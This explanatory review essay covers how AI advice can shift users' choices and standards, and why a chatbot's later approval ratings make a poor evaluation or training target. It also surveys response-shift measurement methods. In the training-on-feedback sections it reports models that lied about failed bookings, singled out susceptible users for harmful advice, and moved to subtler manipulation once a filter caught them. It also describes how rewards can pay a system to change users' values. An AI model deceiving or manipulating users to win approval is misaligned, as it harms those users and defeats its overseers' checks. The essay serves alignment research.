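This experiment suggests that a chatbot could influence people's answers to the question "Would you have made the same choice without the chatbot?" as much as it influenced the choice itself. Adding that question to a questionnaire therefore might not improve the evaluation.

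The researchers recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could correctly identify both the advice and its source. They planned this in advance because they wanted to study people who understood the advice. But people who skim advice may be less affected by it, so the effect on everyone could be smaller. Participants also judged an imaginary case, pushing a stranger off a bridge, which had no consequences for them. Few people have thought hard about that choice, whereas Ruth has had years to think about her parents.

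A later paper, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024), supports the main finding but also shows its limits. In two studies with 1,925 people, ChatGPT's advice affected both moral and non-moral decisions about as much as expert advice did. But it had little effect on some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions, and none when it recommended taking a small reward immediately. People who were more afraid of making mistakes were more open to advice, but trust in AI was unrelated to how open people were.

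### Approval of flattery and false beliefs

In the experiments on writing and moral advice, people didn't notice the AI's influence. People can also approve of systems that influence them badly. Cheng and colleagues found in a 2026 paper in *Science* that people preferred flattering AI models even though those models made them less willing to repair conflicts with others.

Suppose Martin quarrels with his sister and a chatbot tells him that he has nothing to apologise for. He likes the answer and doesn't call her. If the developer surveys him but not his sister, it will record a satisfied user. Martin may still have the same standard, that people who behave badly should apologise, but now think that he didn't behave badly. To test whether his standard has changed, a researcher could ask him to judge the same quarrel between two strangers.

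The ratings that Sharma and colleagues collected from Claude users allow a comparison between conversations that could have led to harm and conversations in which it seems to have happened. They identified actual harm from signs in the conversation itself. Potential for harm went with above-average ratings throughout, but Sharma and colleagues found a split when there were signs of actual harm:

| Harm | Ratings when there was potential for it | Ratings when there were signs of it |
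|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments that aren't the user's own | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions against the user's values | Above average | Well below average |

Users who had adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations well, but users whose actions or value judgments had gone wrong did not. This seems encouraging, because it suggests that people notice when an AI system distorts their values.

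However, the result depends partly on how the researchers identified harm. The signs of distorted actions and value judgments often included expressions of regret, and people who regret something are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. The signs of false beliefs included remarks like "you've opened my eyes", which tend to come from satisfied people. The low ratings for distorted value judgments therefore come largely from users who had noticed the problem, but evaluators should worry most about users who hadn't.

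In conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgments, nearly all users also asked for moral verdicts, with questions such as "am I wrong", and few pushed back on the ones Claude gave. Some of their approval may have been for getting a clear answer, regardless of its content. Someone who asks whether their partner is manipulative may already be fairly sure, and because users weren't randomly assigned to different replies, the data can't show how much Claude changed their views.

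### Advice tailored to the person

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) compared changes in people's decisions with their ratings of the AI that advised them. The researchers asked 240 American investors to rank three anonymous pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. For each company, participants saw real market data, an argument for investing and an argument against. The researchers had chosen companies that people could reasonably rank in any order. Participants discussed their rankings with GPT-5.4 and then ranked the companies again. The AI always argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned without regard to the participant's own.

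For half the participants, the AI tied its arguments to their lives and values. It might mention their job, age or household, or say that they would rather own something lasting than make a quick profit. The other half heard the same recommendation and evidence without these personal details. The researchers separately varied whether the AI matched its way of talking to the participant's personality.

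Among participants who received arguments tailored to their circumstances, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. They also moved further towards the AI's ranking, by an average of 1.48 points compared with 0.98, on a measure of disagreement with a maximum of 4. Matching the AI's style to people's personalities had no reliable effect on their rankings.

Participants rated the AI on seven measures:

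- the quality of its responses;
- whether its ranking was right;
- how intelligent it was;
- how likeable it was;
- how far they trusted its performance;
- how far they trusted it morally;
- whether they would use it again.

Tailoring made no detectable difference to any of these ratings. A developer who compared the two versions by their ratings would conclude that they were equally good and miss that one influenced people's decisions much more. The study had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 0.37 standard deviations or more, so tailoring could still have had a smaller effect on the ratings.

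Participants who heard tailored arguments said that the AI had influenced them more, but recognizing this didn't stop them from following its advice. In Krügel and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people underestimated the AI's influence. The influence was probably easier to see here because the screen showed participants' own first ranking next to the AI's, and the transcript stayed visible while they ranked the companies again.

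Because the AI was arguing for an assigned ranking, its tailored arguments can't have worked only by helping people apply priorities they already held, as Priya's aid did. It could connect the same person's wish for something lasting to whichever company it had to defend. A user who checks such advice against their values may find that it fits well, even though advice for the opposite choice might have fitted just as well.

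The experiment provides limited evidence about personal decisions. The options were similar in quality, so participants lost little by changing the order. Tailoring also had no detectable effect on how likely they said they were to invest in each company, or on their confidence in their rankings. And they ranked the companies again immediately, so the experiment doesn't show whether the changes last, although in other research that Rahman and colleagues cite, conversations with an AI weakened people's conspiracy beliefs for two months.

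### Which experiments measure a standard

Sorting the experiments by what the researchers measured shows how rarely they tested for a changed standard:

| Experiment | What the researchers measured | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Redesigned free-choice studies | Liking for the items after a choice | Opinions |
| Choice blindness with faces | Later choices and ratings of the same faces | Choices and opinions |
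| Choice blindness with moral principles | Which principles people would defend | Stated principles, at least briefly |
| Biased writing assistants | Views on the issue people wrote about | Opinions |
| ChatGPT's moral advice | Judgment of one dilemma | Opinions |
| Flattering models | Willingness to repair conflicts | Intentions |
| Tailored investment advice | Rankings of three companies | Choices |

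Any of these changes could raise a user's later endorsement. Better information will often correct a changed opinion, but not a changed standard.

Simon and colleagues came closer to measuring the standards people judge by when they asked students how much each feature of a job mattered, but their study didn't involve AI. *Deflecting the Value Compass* also came closer by using a values questionnaire, but the shift it found had largely faded by the next dilemma.

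*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that working with a biased AI made people's own judgments of faces more biased. Participants decided whether sets of twelve faces were more sad or more happy overall, first alone for 150 trials and then alongside the AI for 300. They changed their answer 32.7% of the time when the AI disagreed with them, compared with 0.3% when it agreed. The increased bias is a change of standard in a limited sense, because it affects where people draw the line between sad and happy, but it doesn't show any change in what they care about.

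Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, came closest to measuring the weights in Martin's example. They asked people which of two patients should get a donor kidney. One patient always had a longer life expectancy and the other had more dependent children, so the share of decisions that favoured life expectancy showed roughly how people weighed the two. The researchers also gave people a randomly assigned assessment of their values and told them it came from an AI system.

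In the first study, 91 people made ten decisions, read their assessment and then made the same ten decisions again. The assessment had no detectable effect. In the second study, 322 people answered general questions about allocating kidneys, and most then read an assessment before making any decisions. People without an assessment favoured life expectancy in 45% of their decisions, compared with 56% for those who had read that they cared more about life expectancy and 40% for those who had read that they cared more about dependants.

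These differences are suggestive but weak. The first fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the second could easily have been due to chance. When the researchers asked people whether they agreed that they cared more about dependants, the figure rose to 49%, the opposite of what the assessment would lead us to expect. The researchers also did not test whether any change lasted.

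The contrast between the two studies may still matter for AI aids. Chan and colleagues suggest that people in the first study were harder to influence because they had already formed their own rules while making ten decisions. Ruth's chatbot also gave her an assessment when it suggested that her worry about her parents sounded more like guilt than love. She had known her parents all her life, but she may never have had to weigh living near them against a job, so she may have been easier to influence.

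## What happens when later endorsement becomes a training target

So far, the developer has used Ruth's questionnaire only to grade a finished chatbot, but it could also use the answers to train the next version. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many replies, each reply gets a score called a reward, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of reply more common. If the reward is later endorsement, training favours whatever kinds of reply make users more likely to say yes after six months.

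An ordinary chatbot may shift its users' standards by accident, and some of those shifts will lead users to regret their choices. Training on later endorsement would remove the shifts that cause regret and strengthen the ones that cause approval.

Martin's two job offers show the incentive. Job A scores 1.3 higher than job B under his prior weights. The table shows what he would report after four different conversations.

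| What the conversation does | New weight on pay | Job he takes | Gain he reports | Gain by his prior standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves his weights alone | 0.7 | A | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Makes him care more about free time | 0.4 | B | 1.4 | −1.3 |
| Convinces him that only pay matters | 1.0 | A | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Convinces him that only free time matters | 0.0 | B | 5.0 | −1.3 |

Helping Martin to choose can earn a reward of at most 1.3, because he has only two offers. Any reward above that comes from changing him, and the most extreme change earns the highest reward. A developer who saw the average reported gain rise from 1.3 to 5 would probably conclude that its chatbot had become much better at career advice.

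### Learning that a system can rig

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that must learn their goal while already pursuing it. In one example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as a goal. Becoming a banker is easier, so that goal yields 10 points, while becoming a doctor yields 1. Whether the child is learning anything depends on what the parents would say.

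| What the parents would say | What the child's choice of parent affects | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Both would give the same answer, but the child doesn't know which | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Which answer the child gets, but not the odds | Influenceable but not riggable |
| The mother would say banker and the father doctor, and the child knows it | The goal itself | Riggable |

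A learning process is riggable if the learner's actions can change the goal it will end up with on average. It is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the world that the learner discovers but can't alter. Every riggable process is influenceable, but some influenceable ones aren't riggable.

A learner that can rig the process will even give up points to do so. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child a point whichever career the child ends up with. The child still asks her, because 9 points as a banker is better than 1 as a doctor. Yet asking the father would have been a point better by both the banker's goal and the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its goals leads to this kind of certain loss.

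Processes that can be influenced but not rigged also cause trouble. For example, suppose a chess program plays white or black depending on a coin toss and is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it is rewarded for losing instead. It hasn't rigged anything, because it is still equally likely to be rewarded for a white victory or a black one, but losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

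Sometimes a system's best strategy is not to ask. In one simulation, both parents would have said "doctor", but the system asked neither and stayed undecided between the two goals. It went for the banker's money and scored 4.9 points by its own scoring, but −0.1 by the correct goal. A career chatbot could similarly benefit if users with doubts never filled in the questionnaire.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest a remedy, which they illustrate with a goal written in an envelope. If you tell a system to pursue the goal that somebody put in the envelope an hour ago, it can't influence that goal. If you tell it to pursue whatever goal the envelope contains in an hour, it can write the note itself. The remedy is to tell it to pursue the goal that the envelope would have contained if you had never switched the system on. It can still write a note, but the note wouldn't change its goal.

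Later endorsement is like the envelope an hour from now, because the chatbot can influence it. The same remedy would mean rewarding the chatbot according to what Ruth would have thought of the new job if she had never used the chatbot. The developer could only estimate this, and Ruth may not have had a settled view to estimate.

### Which version of the user keeps score

Carroll and colleagues include the user's changing values in their model. At each step, the model has a state of the world and a state of the user's mind, which includes the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect the user's judgments. The system's action can change both. Each state of mind has its own reward function, a rule for scoring what happens. Ruth can therefore score the same conversation differently on the first evening and the third, and the developer has to decide which score to use.

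Bob's case shows how much this decision matters. Each exposure to conspiracy theories is worth −100 by his original standard and +100 by the standard he holds once he has become a conspiracy theorist.

If Bob's final preferences count, the system scores best by converting him, even when it plans for only one step, because he gives the score after he has changed. Later endorsement also judges by final preferences. Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training language models on human feedback resembles this rule, because people compare replies after reading them.

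If his current preferences count at each step, the first exposure scores -100 and each later one scores +100, so converting him yields a net gain from the third step. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a system can change someone permanently. If the change would raise the person's long-run average score, a system that plans far enough ahead will make it. Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably prevent this, because some influence raises the score immediately. Clickbait, for instance, gets a click today and loses the reader's trust only later.

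Judging by initial preferences protects the original Bob. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep him one, and draw him back if he starts to have doubts. Serving initial preferences can also change people in ways they come to hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one. A system that serves his initial preferences will encourage him to become a poet and to remain one even after he wishes he could stop.

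Carroll and colleagues also examine five other objectives:

| What the system aims at | Main problem |
|---|---|
| What the person would value at each point without the system | It gives up on helping people to improve their values beyond that, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Current preferences, but only if they develop as they would have without the system | Doing nothing may be the only option left |
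| Current preferences, looking just one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| One set of preferences chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can still change the person |
| Only what every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

The last of these would rule out even the help that Priya got, because it allows an aid to influence people only if no possible version of them would object. If a more manipulative aid could have raised her weight on pay from 0.4 to 0.7, then one possible Priya would prefer job A, and her objection would be enough to block the advice.

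Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be much use. Their deliberately tiny examples show that an objective can fail, but not how often it would. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people manage, without any theory, to help friends whose values are changing.

### Training on users' ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The model had already had safety training and at first nearly always behaved well. Within a few rounds, it was telling users that it had booked flights when the booking had failed, and encouraging people who wanted to use drugs to do so.

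In one setting, which is close to Ruth's situation, users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it, which could raise their ratings of the chatbot later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that it is unrealistic for every user to have a good experience. But the model could earn its reward by changing what users did, as well as by saying things they liked to hear.

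In another experiment, only 2% of users were willing to reward harmful advice in conversations that resembled therapy. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while still giving everyone else suitable advice. An evaluator who looked at average answers, or read a few dozen transcripts, could easily miss this. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect it either, as the model scored about the same as before training.

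Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the damage. Adding ordinary safety examples had little effect, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another AI model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of travelling instead, which is harder to detect.

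The simulated users gave their ratings within the same short conversation, and the experiment didn't measure whether their standards had changed. It shows that training on approval can produce a model that finds the users who will approve of bad advice, but not that training also teaches models to turn other users into people who will, although doing so would earn the same reward.

### What hindsight corrects

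A natural response is to collect ratings only after users have seen how things turned out. Waiting months for each rating would make training very slow, so Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated the outcomes in *RLHS*. In their main experiments, a chatbot advises a shopper who needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The shopper decides whether to buy, and a language model simulates what happens next before the shopper rates the chatbot.

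Liang and colleagues trained some models this way and others on ratings given right after the conversation, with AI systems playing the shoppers in both cases. As models trained on the immediate ratings, shoppers became more satisfied but did worse. One of these models told a shopper that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with one type of model or the other. Buying something unsuitable scored −1 and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, with higher scores for prices closer to that of the cheapest suitable product. The researchers counted a purchase as regretted if the buyer chose to return it.

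| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Quality of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both models at first, but much more satisfied with one than the other once they knew what they had bought. This is strong evidence that later ratings are better than instant ones when users can be wrong about the facts.

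The method works because the model that predicts the outcome doesn't need to see the conversation. A chatbot can persuade a shopper that a television has 8K resolution, but this doesn't affect the prediction, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. The shopper who gives the rating, however, has seen the conversation. If the chatbot had persuaded them that nobody needs 8K, they could learn that the television lacks it and still be delighted.

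Liang and colleagues didn't test this. They told participants what to look for, and they assumed the user's preferences were fixed in their mathematical argument for hindsight. Martin's preferences weren't fixed, so hindsight wouldn't change his answer. Hindsight might even make the remaining problem relatively more important, because a system that can no longer gain approval by misleading people about results can still gain it by improving their choices or changing their standards.

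### Putting a limit on influence

Another approach is to let the system seek approval but restrict how far it may move people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried this with simulated users of a content recommender. They measured the movement from two baselines. One was the users' initial preferences. The other was the preferences users would have developed if the system had shown them items at random, which the researchers treated as a rough stand-in for natural change.

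One recommender was trained to maximise engagement over time, as judged by the users' preferences at each moment. Another was trained to score well by those preferences and by both baselines, with equal weight on each.

| Score for the recommended items, judged by | Engagement only | With both baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
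| Their preferences after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The first recommender drew users towards preferences that were easy to satisfy. They were highly engaged, but with items that their earlier selves would have found worthless. Adding the baselines largely prevented this, but engagement fell by about 30%. The second recommender predictably did better on measures that its training rewarded, and the researchers had designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded. But the size of the loss matters, because a company that competes for users might not accept it.

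*Constructive Alignment* sets firm limits on how far people's expected preferences with the system can differ from the baseline under the reference policy, both at each step and in total over the whole period. It separately requires that people endorse what happened, but judges this by their preferences at the end, so the limits have to provide most of the protection against self-ratification.

Suppose the developer measures the gap in Martin's weight on pay once a month for a year, and allows a gap of up to 0.2 in any month and a total of 1 over the year. A gap of 0.2 that disappears after two months adds up to 0.4, which is within the limit, while a gap of 0.1 that lasts all year adds up to 1.2 and exceeds it. Limiting the total suits the problem well because it restricts lasting changes more, and only a lasting change can raise later endorsement.

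*Constructive Alignment* describes the cap at each step as a limit on speed, but its formula limits only the size of the gap. Martin's weight could therefore fall from 0.7 to 0.5 in a single evening, which would make him prefer job B, because his preference switches at about 0.56. Someone who starts at 0.57 would switch after a much smaller push, so even a strict limit offers little protection to people facing a close decision.

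The formula also compares averages. If an aid were equally likely to raise Martin's weight to 0.9 or lower it to 0.5, his expected weight would still be 0.7, and the measured influence would be zero. An evaluator could avoid this by measuring how far each person's weight moves and then averaging those distances.

### Who chooses the baseline

Any such limit depends on what the evaluator compares the aid with. For Ruth, the baseline could be deciding alone, talking to a friend, seeing a careers adviser or using a different chatbot. An adviser might also have asked what she wanted from the next ten years, so the chatbot would seem less influential compared with an adviser than with deciding alone. A developer that used last year's version of its own chatbot as the baseline might find almost no influence.

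*Constructive Alignment* does not settle on one baseline. It suggests that minimal intervention may be the right baseline in some settings, but that a human tutor may be a better one in education. It also acknowledges that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when people's preferences are already developing in a harmful way, as in addiction. The recommender study had a similar problem. Its ideal baseline would have been how people's preferences change when they can look at everything and decide freely what to take in, but nobody can collect data on that. Random recommendations only approximate this, and they influence people too.

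These choices involve value judgments, so there is a good case for having someone other than the developer make them, before seeing the results. Users could also have a say. Ruth, for example, might accept only as much influence as a good friend would have.

### When the change is learning

A limit on influence also restricts good influence. Nadia's writing course changed her idea of a good essay far more than a year without lessons would have, so a strict limit would have stopped her teacher halfway.

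Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled what can go wrong when an assistant holds people to their past values. In their model, circumstances change steadily, and with them the values that would serve people best. Users gradually learn from experience. Meanwhile, each user's assistant builds up a picture of their values from past behaviour, and pulls them back towards it. In the simplest version, with one user and one assistant, the user ends up behind by a constant amount:

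lag = speed of change × (pull + updating) / (updating × learning)

Here "pull" is how strongly the assistant draws the user towards its picture of them, "updating" is how quickly it revises that picture, and "learning" is how quickly the user learns from experience. With the simulations' default values (0.1, 0.1 and 0.05), the user is 40 steps behind. The lag would be 20 steps with no pull, or 24 if the assistant updated five times as fast.

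At the default settings, the gap between the user and the assistant's picture of them is 10 steps, however strong the pull is. Tomašev and colleagues assume that people keep using an assistant as long as this gap is small, so a stronger pull leaves users further behind without reducing their use of it. In one simulation with a sudden, very large change in circumstances, users with a strongly pulling assistant remained badly adapted while their use of it stayed high, so a developer who looked only at usage would see nothing wrong.

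The result depends on assuming that some set of values fits the circumstances best and that experience leads people towards it. That may be reasonable for values about how to work in a changing economy, but it is much less clear that it holds for how much Ruth should care about living near her parents. Still, the model shows that an aid can win lasting approval by keeping people's values as they are, as well as by changing them. A developer that penalised every departure from a user's initial values could create much the same problem.

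The obvious solution is to limit only the changes that aren't learning. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly argues that AI systems should follow "legitimate" changes in people's moral preferences and may ignore others, such as those that occur when people didn't think through all the information in front of them. It adds that this requires understanding what caused the change. The developer would therefore need a process test, such as having graders read Ruth's transcripts.

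But if passing the process test affects the reward, the test becomes a training target as well. Training would then favour conversations that look to the graders like learning, much as the booking model moved from lying to subtler discouragement once a filter removed its lies. It would probably be safer for the developer to keep some process tests out of training and use them only to check the finished chatbot.

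## Measuring whether the standard itself has moved

An evaluator can also try to directly measure changes in users' standards. Researchers have worked on this since the 1970s, because training courses and medical treatments often change how people rate themselves.

### A real change, a stretched scale or a new concept

Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager (1976) studied programmes meant to improve how organisations work. Researchers usually judged such programmes by giving people the same questionnaire before and after, and the three authors pointed out that a different answer could mean several things. Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson (1980), in *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change*, explain their terms:

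- Alpha change is a real change in the thing rated. Managers behave differently after a course, and their staff rate them differently on an unchanged scale.
- Beta change is a stretched or shifted scale. Someone gives a certain behaviour a 2 at first and gives identical behaviour a 3 later.
- Gamma change is a changed concept. After a course on "peer leadership", the phrase means something different to the people who took it.

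Ruth's rating of her life could rise after she moves because her life is better (alpha), because she gives high marks more readily (beta), or because her idea of a good life no longer includes Sunday lunch with her parents (gamma).

Bedeian and colleagues tried to detect beta change by asking people about their ideal situation as well as their actual one. An employee might rate how often her coworkers share new ideas, and then how often she would like them to. A course can change what her coworkers do, but the researchers assumed it could change her ideal ratings only by changing how she uses the scale or her concept of what she is rating. If her ideal ratings on three questions go from 2, 3 and 4 to 3, 4 and 5, her scale has probably moved up by a point. The researcher then adds a point to her earlier ratings of actual conditions. If she rated actual sharing at 3 before the course and 4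 after it, the corrected earlier rating is also 4, so nothing has really improved. If her old and new ideal ratings barely correlate, she may be reading the questions differently, and this correction won't help.

This works less well for an AI aid, because the evaluator wants to know about people's ideals themselves. If Martin's ideal amount of free time goes up, he may simply want more of it. Bedeian and colleagues would count that as gamma change by definition, and treat it as an obstacle to measuring something else.

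### The workshop that seemed to backfire

The psychologist George Howard came across the problem while evaluating an Air Force workshop meant to make people less dogmatic. According to *A Review of the Retrospective Pretest* (Nimon and Allen, 2007), participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the workshop than before it. Howard and his colleagues interviewed them and found that the workshop had changed the participants' view of how dogmatic they had been at the start.

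The researchers repeated the study with two groups. One rated its dogmatism before and after the workshop and reported no change. The other rated both its earlier and its present dogmatism only after the workshop, and 71% of that group reported becoming less dogmatic.

To test which kind of rating was more accurate, the researchers needed evidence other than the participants' opinions. In one later study, students interviewed volunteer clients before and after a semester-long course in helping skills, and judges who rated the interviews found that the students had improved. The students' own ratings from before and after the course showed no overall improvement. But when they looked back and rated their earlier skills again, comparing those new ratings with their after-course ratings did show improvement. The students could recall their original ratings almost exactly, so forgetting doesn't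 explain the difference. In another study, women in groups meant to make them more assertive revised their view of how they had been beforehand, while women in a control group did not.

Howard called this response shift, a change in a self-report that comes from a changed standard and not from a change in the thing rated. In 1999, Sprangers and Schwartz adapted the idea for medicine and divided it into three parts, which Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, illustrate:

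| Part | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | The person's internal scale | A patient rates his back pain 5 out of 10. After the agony of renal colic, he rates the same back pain 3. |
| Reprioritisation | How much different things matter | After a car crash leaves someone with a permanent disability, relationships matter more to their quality of life than physical ability. |
| Reconceptualisation | What the concept includes | After depression, someone counts exhaustion as part of mental health instead of physical health. |

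Martin reprioritised when he changed his weights. Ruth's decision to call her worry "guilt" is closer to reconceptualisation. Recalibration alone wouldn't change which job either of them prefers.

Response shift seems to be common but modest in size. In *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 150 studies of patients, 130 of which had detected response shift. But the studies ran an average of 32 tests each, and only 16% of the tests found a shift. The typical recalibration was 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, and changes in priorities or concepts were usually smaller.

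Averages can hide larger shifts in individuals. Among patients who had knee ligament surgery, three quarters recalibrated by 10 or more points out of 100 on at least one questionnaire, according to *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*. Because some moved up and others down, much of the movement could cancel out in a group average.

### The then-test

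Howard's method of asking people to rate their earlier state again is now known as the then-test. In its full form it has three steps:

1. Before the course or treatment, people rate themselves.
2. Afterwards, they rate themselves again.
3. Straight after that, they rate how they were at the start, as they see it now.

Suppose Ruth rates her life a 7 before she uses the chatbot and an 8 six months after she moves. Looking back, she now rates her old life a 4. The drop from 7 to 4 suggests that her scale has moved by 3 points. On her current scale, her life has improved by 4 points.

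Howard recommended using the last figure as the measure of improvement, which makes sense for a course that teaches people to see their own faults. But it would make the developer's problem worse by turning a gain of 1 into a gain of 4, because Ruth would be judging both her lives by the standard the chatbot helped to form. The developer should treat the 3-point gap as a warning and leave the 4-point gain out of its results.

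The then-test can also give a false warning that the standard has moved. It assumes that people use the same standard for both later ratings and remember their earlier state accurately. In *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015) checked both assumptions by having 24 cancer patients think aloud as they answered seven questions about their quality of life. The patients did this before radiotherapy, and on the last day of treatment they gave their current ratings and the then-test ratings one after the other.

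Patients changed their point of comparison 83 times between the two sets of ratings on that last day, but only 70 times between the first interview and the last. For example, one woman rated her current quality of life 3, comparing it with life before cancer, and then rated the week before her treatment 7, comparing it with how she felt now. Patients thought of the same period as they had originally, and described it in a similar way, in only 60 of 162 then-test answers. Taminiau-Bloem and colleagues concluded that the then-test may simply replace one set of biases with another.

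People also infer what they used to be like from their beliefs about change. If they expect a course to have helped, they may conclude that they were worse before it. *Assessment of two different types of bias*, a study of medical students, found signs of this. Students rated their earlier skills slightly lower in hindsight, and slightly lower again when the form put their past and present ratings side by side. If a chatbot tells Ruth that she has finally stopped living for her parents, she may come to believe that she has changed for the better, and so remember her old life as unhappier than it was.

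### Rating the same fictional people

Anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of fictional people, don't rely on users' memory. Users rate the same vignettes before and after using the aid. Because the descriptions stay the same, a different rating should mean that the user's standard has changed.

The method requires users to judge the fictional people by the same standard they apply to themselves (response consistency) and to understand each description in the same way as everyone else (vignette equivalence). Descriptions should therefore be precise, for example "3 days within 4 weeks" instead of "often".

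Topp, Heesen and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, designed their vignettes carefully. They interviewed patients to find out which problems were common, tested drafts, and matched each fictional patient's sex and diagnosis to the reader's. They then asked 100 people with multiple sclerosis or psoriasis to rate 16 vignettes, and 93 of them rated the vignettes again three to six months later. The researchers expected to find response shift because they had picked patients whose health was likely to change in the meantime.

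Instead, the ratings went up and down with no clear pattern. The average rating did not change reliably for 13 of the 16 vignettes, but individual patients' ratings agreed poorly with their own earlier ones. Agreement for each vignette was between 0.11 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect. Asking patients to explain their ratings also didn't reveal whether they had changed how they judged.

This is a serious problem for anyone using vignettes to study one person. It may matter less in a large group, where random ups and downs tend to cancel out, but real shifts in opposite directions tend to cancel out too.

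### Testing whether the questions still measure the same thing

Statisticians can look for a moved standard without asking people anything extra. Suppose a questionnaire has several questions that all partly reflect one underlying thing, such as mental health. The most common approach, structural equation modelling, predicts each answer with a formula like this:

answer = starting point + weight × underlying level + error

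The researcher estimates the formula before and after a treatment to check whether it has changed. If people with the same underlying level give higher answers to one question after the treatment, its starting point has moved, which suggests recalibration. A change in the question's weight suggests reprioritisation. If a question is connected with the underlying level at only one of the two times, people may have reconceptualised it.

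*Detecting response shift in health-related quality of life measurement* applied this to people with high blood pressure who attended a four-week health programme. Their general mental health got worse, but they rated their social functioning better than that decline would predict. The study suggests that health education and comparing themselves with others may have changed their standards. But meeting other patients every week might simply have improved their social lives.

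Sébille, Lix and colleagues (2021) give a similar example in *Critical examination of current response shift methods*. Patients who report less acute pain but the same pain in general may have got used to acute pain, or they may have taken painkillers that work only on acute pain. The formula changes in both cases. Similarly, Martin might stop linking his commute to his satisfaction with work because he cares less about the commute, or because his new employer lets him work on the train.

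The method also assumes that users' standards have shifted on only a minority of the questions, and in the same direction for most people. An aid that made users feel better about every part of their lives would violate the first assumption, and the model could misclassify the changed standard as a real improvement.

Sébille and colleagues examined 11 methods and found that none was best for every purpose. *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods* (Sprangers, Sawatzky and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up paper, concludes that no existing quantitative method can firmly attribute its results to a change in what people mean by their answers. It recommends interviewing at least some of the participants. That is sensible, but if an interviewer asks Ruth what changed, the chatbot may have influenced her account.

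### Writing the criteria down first

The developer could avoid much of this guesswork by asking users what matters to them before they open the aid and later checking their choices against those answers.

Medical researchers already do something like this with patient decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or websites that help people choose between treatments. Patients rate how much various features of the treatments matter to them. Researchers work out which treatment best fits each patient's ratings, then check whether the patient chose it. They then calculate the share of patients whose choices match their values.

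Relatively few studies of decision aids have reported whether patients' choices match their values. Among 86 studies, *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids* found only 13 that measured this match, but 59 measurements of patients' knowledge.

Many decision aids include exercises to help patients clarify their values, such as ranking the features of each treatment or dividing points among them. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of randomised trials and found that these exercises reduced the share of choices that conflicted with patients' values by about 4 percentage points. *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues, 2024) found that one such exercise improved the match between patients' choices and their values without making patients feel any clearer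 about those values. A developer who asked only whether users felt clearer would have missed this improvement.

However, the aid may help produce the values that researchers use to score it. *The evaluation of a rectal cancer decision aid* describes a plan to test an aid for patients choosing between having their bowel reconnected and having a permanent stoma, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. The team wrote a six-question values scale specially for the aid. The scale measures what patients care about, but according to the plan, answering it will also help them clarify their values. That may be good for patients, but it makes the measurement part of the treatment.

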